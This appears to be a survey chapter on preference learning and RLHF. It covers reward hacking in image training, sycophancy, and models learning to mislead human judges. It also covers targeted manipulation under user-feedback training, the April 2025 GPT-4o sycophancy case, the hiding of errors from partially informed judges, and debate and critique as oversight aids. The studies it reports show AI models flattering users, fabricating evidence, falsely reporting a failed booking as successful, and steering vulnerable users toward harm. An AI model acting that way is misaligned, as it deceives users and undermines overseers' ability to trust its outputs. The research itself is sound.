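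Pref-GRPO instead has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins. The Pref-GRPO paper argues that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so small differences no longer get magnified. This can't be the full explanation, because GRPO normalises win rates too. The four images above would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the original scores were evenly spaced, switching to win rates wouldn't change the advantages. Win rates also keep one image with an extreme score from dominating its group, and a model that sees two images together may rank them more accurately.

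An experiment with UnifiedReward separates these effects. The table gives scores on UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow their prompts.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench |
|---|---|
| None | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 |

Converting the same scores to win rates clearly reduced the sample images' drift towards darkness, but it added only 0.7 points. The pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the gain in following prompts came from the better judge. Reversing a random tenth of its verdicts lowered the result to 67.92. That test covers only random errors, so a policy could still exploit a consistent preference of the judge.

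The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. With 8 images per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Costs, and who judged the results

| Measure | Main extra cost | Who or what judged the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| New labels in every round | Human labelling and repeated training | A reward model |
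| Ensemble | Several reward models to train and run | Reward models, automatic measures and GPT-4o |
| GARDO | Two small scorers | Automatic scores |
| Bayesian non-negative model | Little | GPT-4.1, and two experts on 50 pairs |
| DDRL | Stored examples and some extra computation | Fifteen researchers, about 9,600 votes |
| GRPO-Guard | Almost none | Three image scorers, and people on 100 pairs |
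| Pref-GRPO | Reward computation takes two to four times as long | Gemini 2.5 Pro and image scorers |

The evidence for repeated labelling, ensembles, GARDO and Pref-GRPO comes entirely from other models' judgements. In the Pref-GRPO study, people checked 400 of Gemini's individual decisions, and Gemini matched their majority 83% of the time, but nobody asked people which images they preferred. DDRL has by far the best human evidence, although the voters were researchers, not ordinary users. The human evaluation of GRPO-Guard was smaller, but people made the right comparison, directly between its images and those from uncorrected training.

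## When the judges are mistaken or can be influenced

The measures in the last section are meant to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. They don't help when the reward model correctly predicts human judgements that are wrong. Suppose a user repeats a myth about nutrition, and most people who compare two replies prefer the one that confirms it. An accurate reward model will score that reply higher, and neither more labels nor an ensemble will correct this.

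*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether people with limited time approve of it, and the automatic score used in place of their judgement during training. If the score diverges from people's approval, developers can usually see the damage by reading some outputs. This check may not work when approval diverges from correctness, because developers can be fooled too.

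### Why approval could replace quality

The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. Training makes outputs more common if judges approve of them.
2. Approval and quality come apart where judges can't check the output.
3. Optimisation therefore favours outputs that win approval without being good.

The first step just describes the training objective. The second step describes cases in which evaluating an output is no easier than producing it. There is already good evidence for this step, such as the finding that crowdworkers overlooked errors in confidently worded answers.

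The third step does not necessarily follow, because judges usually approve of correct answers too. A policy that can find correct answers may earn its reward by giving them. Training is likely to favour convincing errors mainly when they are easier to produce than correct answers.

### Flattery in preference data

The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since superseded. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. If a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake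 on 98% of questions.

To test whether human judgements reward such behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. However, truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

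Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but the persuasive reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

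Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They probably couldn't tell which reply was right. Vanity can't explain their choices, because they weren't the users whose views the other reply confirmed. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a reward model to help pick each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

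### Does preference training cause the flattery?

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less influenced by answers the user had suggested and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often and its feedback became more biased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

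In a further test, the researchers instructed a model to write sycophantic replies, sampled 4,096 for each misconception and used a scorer to choose one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred truthful replies would have done so about 25% of the time, because the sample sometimes contained none. Adding a request for truthful answers before the conversation improved the reward model's choices somewhat, so it could detect some sycophancy that it didn't penalise by default.

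More recent work shows more clearly when the behaviour appears. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected. Every version with further training dropped answers at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitation of example replies as well as preference training, so the result doesn't show that human comparisons caused the behaviour.

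Developers have reduced the problem, according to their own measures. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Such scores don't measure how people perceive the replies, a limitation that *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found in all the research it reviewed. Changing an answer after an objection can also be sensible, since the user may know better.

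### Outputs that convince without being correct

A policy can also mislead judges who have no stake in the answer. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program. They had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per output and programmers had ten, and both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

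| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model from chatbot votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

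Training hardly improved correctness in any of the three settings. In the first, it left judges less accurate than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so judges relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result.

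However, the reading experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the text at all. When the researchers reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A policy trained under these conditions can still learn to sound right, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

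Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model that reasoned before answering and gave both networks the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

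Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic supervision, though their paper had not mentioned these limits. The human measurements still show that people accepted many more wrong outputs after training, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary preference training would produce such outputs. Together, the two studies fit the view that a policy learns to persuade when it has no practical way to be correct.

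### Training on users' own ratings

Training on ratings from a chatbot's own users gives a policy new ways to exploit its judges. A user's messages reveal that person's beliefs, mood and needs, which the policy can use to win a higher rating. It has no such information about a paid annotator, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test situations, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users in therapy-like conversations to act on harmful wishes. When a flight-booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to report success, because users gave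 it bad ratings when it mentioned the error.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Training on all users' ratings also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

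The study used language models to play all the users, in situations designed so that manipulation would earn good ratings. It therefore shows what training on such ratings can produce, but not how many real people would give them. Even if few would, the 2% result shows that a small minority is enough for training to produce manipulation.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about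 a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

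Testing before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well. Among other things, such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. They can therefore show that training has pleased users, but not whether pleasing them was a mistake.

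Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

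### Judges who see only part of what happened

The simulated users rewarded the false booking reports because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. It assumes that a judge sees some of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better given that belief. An ordinary reward model fitted to these preferences learns how good the agent's behaviour looks to the judge.

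In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation is worth 6, doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −7, because it is harder to repair. Half of all attempts succeed. The judge sees only a log, which is empty if the agent did nothing or hid a failure. The last two columns show how good each strategy looks to judges who think an empty log means a hidden failure 10% and 90% of the time, respectively.

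| Strategy | True value | Trusting judge (10%) | Suspicious judge (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.15 |

The trusting judge's preferences teach the agent to hide errors, although this is the worst strategy. Hiding stops being rewarded only when the judge's suspicion exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of the example and found that the behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

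Their main theorem describes the possible failures. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training finds the policy that looks best to the judges, but it is actually worse than the best policy. The judges must then overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, though the agent need not intend to deceive. They call the smaller underestimation *overjustification* when the agent spends effort proving that it did good work and achieves less as a result. For example, a student might use a whole weekly meeting to report on last week's work and leave no time to plan the next.

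The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the judge. It also applies to DPO, because DPO fits the same preferences. It doesn't predict how large the loss will be.

If developers knew what judges believe about the parts hidden from them, they could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the beliefs would leave some information missing. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so comparisons of logs can't distinguish the values of those two outcomes. For real people and complicated tasks, nobody has a reliable list of such beliefs.

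### Expert judges

The simplest remedy is to use judges who know more or have more time. Wen and colleagues screened their readers and removed those who did badly in training, yet the remaining readers were wrong more than 40% of the time even before reinforcement learning. They had three minutes per text, but the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people without a time limit. More time probably matters as much as expertise here, but it makes each label several times as expensive.

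Experts also need the authority to act on what they notice. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that did not show up in the company's measurements, but the company released the update anyway.

### Model-written critiques and filters

Another model can point out faults that a judge would overlook. Saunders and colleagues found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, including deliberately misleading summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked with it.

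A model can also remove bad examples from the training data without involving a person. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations it considered harmful, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter let this through. Mixing in ordinary safety data was less effective. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the policy's scores on safety tests.

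### Debate

In a debate, two models or people argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) reported an early negative result in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

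All three studies used reading questions with a known answer, and the judges couldn't read the full text. Debate therefore helped most clearly when the debaters could quote evidence that the judge lacked. It is less certain to help a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it. The studies measured judges' accuracy, and higher accuracy on a fixed set of debates doesn't establish that a policy trained on the judges' verdicts would become more truthful. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisted evaluation hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

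### Checking outcomes

When a result can be checked, developers can reward it directly instead of rewarding the impression it makes. Wen and colleagues retrained their models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. Their confidence in the programs also became more accurate. In the reading task, however, the reward gave no incentive to improve the explanations, which were so unconvincing that judges often chose "unsure".

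A partial outcome check can fail in the same way as a hurried judge. The programming reward in the main experiment, for example, covered only the two easiest tests. Even a complete check of the answer leaves out how the model reached it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a checker may give the same reward to a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

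Other outcomes arrive too late to be a convenient reward. It may take months to learn whether a chatbot gave good advice to someone in distress. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would capture some of these delayed outcomes, but satisfaction is still the user's judgement, and a user who was misled may remain satisfied.

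## Whose preferences are learned, and whether preferences capture values

Judges can prefer different outputs without any of them making a mistake. A reward model gives each output a single score, so fitting it to their judgements means combining conflicting preferences into one ranking.

Suppose five judges rank three replies to the same prompt from best to worst. Three of them say A, B, C, and the other two say B, C, A. The table shows how many judges prefer the reply in each row to the reply in each column.

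| | over A | over B | over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But if the training data contain each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes ranks B first. With A's score set to 0, B gets 0.31 and C gets −1.24. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% of these judges prefer A.

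Policy training then magnifies the gap. If the reference model generates A and B equally often and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy generates B about 21 times as often as A.

### The Borda rule

B comes first because it has the most wins in total. Ranking options by total wins is called the Borda rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit follows this rule whenever something that affects people's choices, such as who is judging, is hidden from the reward model.

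Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the learned scores rank outputs in the order of their actual win rates. When the loss is at its minimum, each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. In the example, the fit predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time, which averages 70% and matches B's seven wins out of ten. Raising an output's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual win rates must follow the same order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output.

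The Borda rule has some merit, since two of the five judges put A last and nobody puts B last. The rule favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority prefers. Critics object that this rewards bland replies.

B wins only because C is included, which is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. All five judges rank C directly below B, so C could be a clumsier paraphrase of B, and language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. It works if people's preferences change gradually from one reply to a similar one, but developers have to decide what counts as similar.

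Routine data cleaning can also change the voting rule. To remove noise, some teams collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority answer. The fitted model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which changes the winner to A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three judges who favour A falsely rank C above B, A still has six wins but B drops to five. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but a company's customers might.

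### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each output's score can be set independently, the Borda rule at least respects unanimity, meaning that B scores higher than C if everyone prefers B to C. Real reward models can't set scores independently, because the same network weights determine every score.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score an output as a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights. They proved that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can produce a model that ranks output B above output A even when every judge prefers A. Because one set of weights must fit all comparisons, training may get a small difference wrong, even one on which everyone agrees, to match larger differences elsewhere. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work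 extended the result to richer kinds of reward model.

Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that avoids the problem. Among the outputs the model can rank first, it gives first place to the one with the most majority wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on, without contradicting a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common.

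### How much people care

A comparison doesn't record how strongly someone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. Including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but four out of five comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

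No algorithm can always avoid this using the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that different populations can produce identical comparisons even though different outputs are best for them on average. They also proved that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every output. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition, because opinions vary far more about one reply than about the other.

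Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit from the trained policy. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model with sharpness s. At s = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

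If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is 2.53 for s = 5. Even the best method can therefore end up with only about 40% of the achievable benefit. For large s and no limit on KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice this minimum. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with s.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum for large s, with or without the limit. It trains a policy against rival policies, without using scores, to find one whose outputs people prefer at least half the time against any rival. In the five-judge example, that policy always writes A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the policy writes each reply a third of the time.

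These figures are for the worst-case population. They show that good average results aren't guaranteed, but they are little help in estimating how far any real chatbot falls short.

### Who judges chatbots

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on real disagreement. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Most datasets include no information about the raters, but PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

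The models' ranking depended on who judged them. Relative to the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of these differences could reflect the few countries sampled in each region or the topics participants chose. But participants also disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. Models chosen only by men in the US sample suited the sample as a whole worse than those chosen by a representative group of the same size. Models chosen by 100 white participants suited the US sample better on average than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but suited non-white participants worse.

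No model could have satisfied everyone. When US participants saw replies from four models, even the most popular model was their first choice only 45% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but people would still disagree about what they want from newer ones.

### Who judges images

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that safety ratings of generated images also varied with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Black raters systematically disagreed with raters from other groups, so they would tend to be outvoted if everyone's ratings were pooled.

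Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how optimising images for a scorer changes the appearance of the people in them. They kept each image generator fixed and adjusted its starting noise to raise the score. In one test, the starting images showed workers from several racial groups, and the prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", didn't mention race. According to an automatic classifier, optimising for HPS turned 89% of the non-white subjects white, and optimising for ImageReward turned 76% of them white. In another test, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images classed as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

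These biases may also come from sources other than human judges. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, turned 36% of the non-white subjects white, though the classifier used to measure this was also built on CLIP and may have misread some faces.

Other tests suggest caution about claims of racial preference. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) changed the skin tone in pictures and rescored them with four common scorers. Darker skin seemed to score higher on synthetic faces, but not on 210 real faces, where any change from the original lowered the score. This casts some doubt on the comparisons of matched faces in *Bias at the End of the Score*, but less on the changes that occurred during optimisation.

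The link to human taste is clearer for beauty. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models including PickScore and HPSv3 gave higher scores to attractive faces. CLIP, the base for several of these models, did not show this bias, so the bias probably came from the preference data. It was weaker in ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put less emphasis on personal taste.

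### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed replacing the single score with a distribution. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each output, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both spreads are 2, it is only 64%. A wide spread marks an output on which judgements conflict.

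The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the reward models which labels were for helpfulness and which for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A version that predicted a distribution of scores did so 13% of the time when the researchers used the bottom 1% of the distribution as its score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on this cautious scoring, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when they used the average.

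Scoring by the lowest values gives great weight to whoever objects most. That is sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but it could let a small minority keep useful information, such as advice on contraception, from everyone else.

### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

Developers can also fit a reward model to each group of like-minded judges, or to each user. A chatbot could then offer several answers, or choose the one that suits the person asking. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a model of their own, so most methods learn a small set of shared components and estimate how to weight them for each user.

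Personalisation has so far worked less well than one might expect. On the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, reward models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, well below the best general model. The benchmark was difficult for them because it contained only one question per user.

Halpern and colleagues warn that better personal models could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Such models would also give a policy more of the personal detail it needs to manipulate a user. And a personal reward can't settle questions where one person's answer affects others.

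### Choosing the voting rule openly

Developers could choose a rule for combining preferences and defend it, instead of accepting the Borda rule by default. Every rule disadvantages some people. In the five-judge example, a model trained with Nash learning always produces A, so the two judges who ranked A last never get a reply they like better.

Some aims also need more information than ordinary labels contain. Suppose one reply gives everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. Single comparisons from anonymous judges can't reveal this difference. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person would be enough under certain assumptions, if developers can link them. More detailed records of judges would make fairer rules possible but would reduce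 the judges' privacy somewhat.

Gans argues that developers should often apply preferences after training rather than build them in, because a model trained on one fixed weighting of aims is less useful when aims differ or change later. He adds that this requires users who can apply preferences well. When that takes too much effort, building them in can be better.

None of these remedies is established practice, and most developers still pool their labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the contractors aren't representative, a policy trained on their pooled labels doesn't optimise "society's preferences".

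### The case against learning values from preferences

Suppose a developer found a representative sample and a fair voting rule. The reward would still measure only what people prefer. To conclude that an AI system should pursue it, one needs three premises:

1. People's choices between outputs reveal their preferences.
2. Those preferences are informed and stable enough to act on.
3. What people prefer is what the system ought to do.

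Critics reject all three. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough philosophical case. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) takes an engineering approach, separating problems that better RLHF could solve from those that need another method. It includes in the second group the difficulty of representing even one person's values with a reward function, and the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single one.

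Choices are an unreliable guide to preferences because people also guess, hurry and follow instructions. They may also have no settled preference to reveal, as the inconsistent ratings discussed earlier suggest. In PRISM, participants said before talking to the models how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, but these answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. The design of the task may explain part of the mismatch, but a developer would still have to decide which set of answers to believe.

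Comparisons also leave out the reasons for people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rankings lose the richness of human values, and that people may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. A single score implies a fixed rate even if people don't have one.

People's preferences can be ill-informed. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Preferences also change, and a chatbot can influence them. A system trained on its users' future ratings could earn higher ratings by making those users easier to please.

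The premise that people's preferences determine what a system ought to do is the most doubtful of the three. Even unanimous preferences among the people asked don't cancel what is owed to everyone else. A user may be delighted with a convincing fake review, and a judge comparing two drafts may pick the more convincing one, but the readers it deceives have no say in either choice. Similarly, even if HPS had reproduced its judges' taste exactly, that would hardly justify turning black doctors white.

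Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning AI systems with standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. For instance, a tutor should meet the standards of good teaching, which include setting exercises the student would rather skip.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of preference learning can accept most of these points and treat preferences as evidence of what is good rather than as its definition. A doctor takes a patient's description of pain seriously without treating it as a diagnosis. Weak or biased evidence can still be useful, and developers can give more weight to judgements people made with time and information.

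Treating preferences as evidence is a good answer to worries about hasty or ill-informed choices, but ordinary training doesn't do this. Reinforcement learning raises the score as if it were the goal. Developers who regard preferences as evidence should also limit how hard they optimise, check outcomes where they can, and overrule the judges when there is better evidence.

Another reply is that judges needn't report their own tastes. They, or a model in their place, can apply written principles, such as a rule that a summary must be accurate. The weaker beauty bias in ImageReward suggests that instructions make a difference. People also broadly agree on some principles. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little variation. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average,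 with wide variation.

Halpern and colleagues object that written principles only move the problem, because somebody still has to combine different people's views about which principles to adopt and decide what happens when two of them conflict. The objection is correct, but the move is worthwhile because people can read a principle and argue about it, which they can't do with a network's weights.

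The remaining reply is that every alternative to using preferences is at least as contestable. Philosophers disagree about ethics, laws differ between countries, and experts have interests of their own. A developer who sets aside people's preferences has to rely on some other judgement, most likely the developer's own. Voters in democracies face the same difficulty, and accept election results without believing that the majority is always right.

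The comparison with democracy supports consulting people, but not the way preferences are currently collected. Voters know that they are voting, have an equal say and can change their minds at the next election. Most preference labels come from hired contractors or from users clicking on a reply, and nobody chose these people to represent anyone. Even PRISM, which set out to widen participation, describes the participation it offers as thin, because the people who give feedback rarely share in the benefits.
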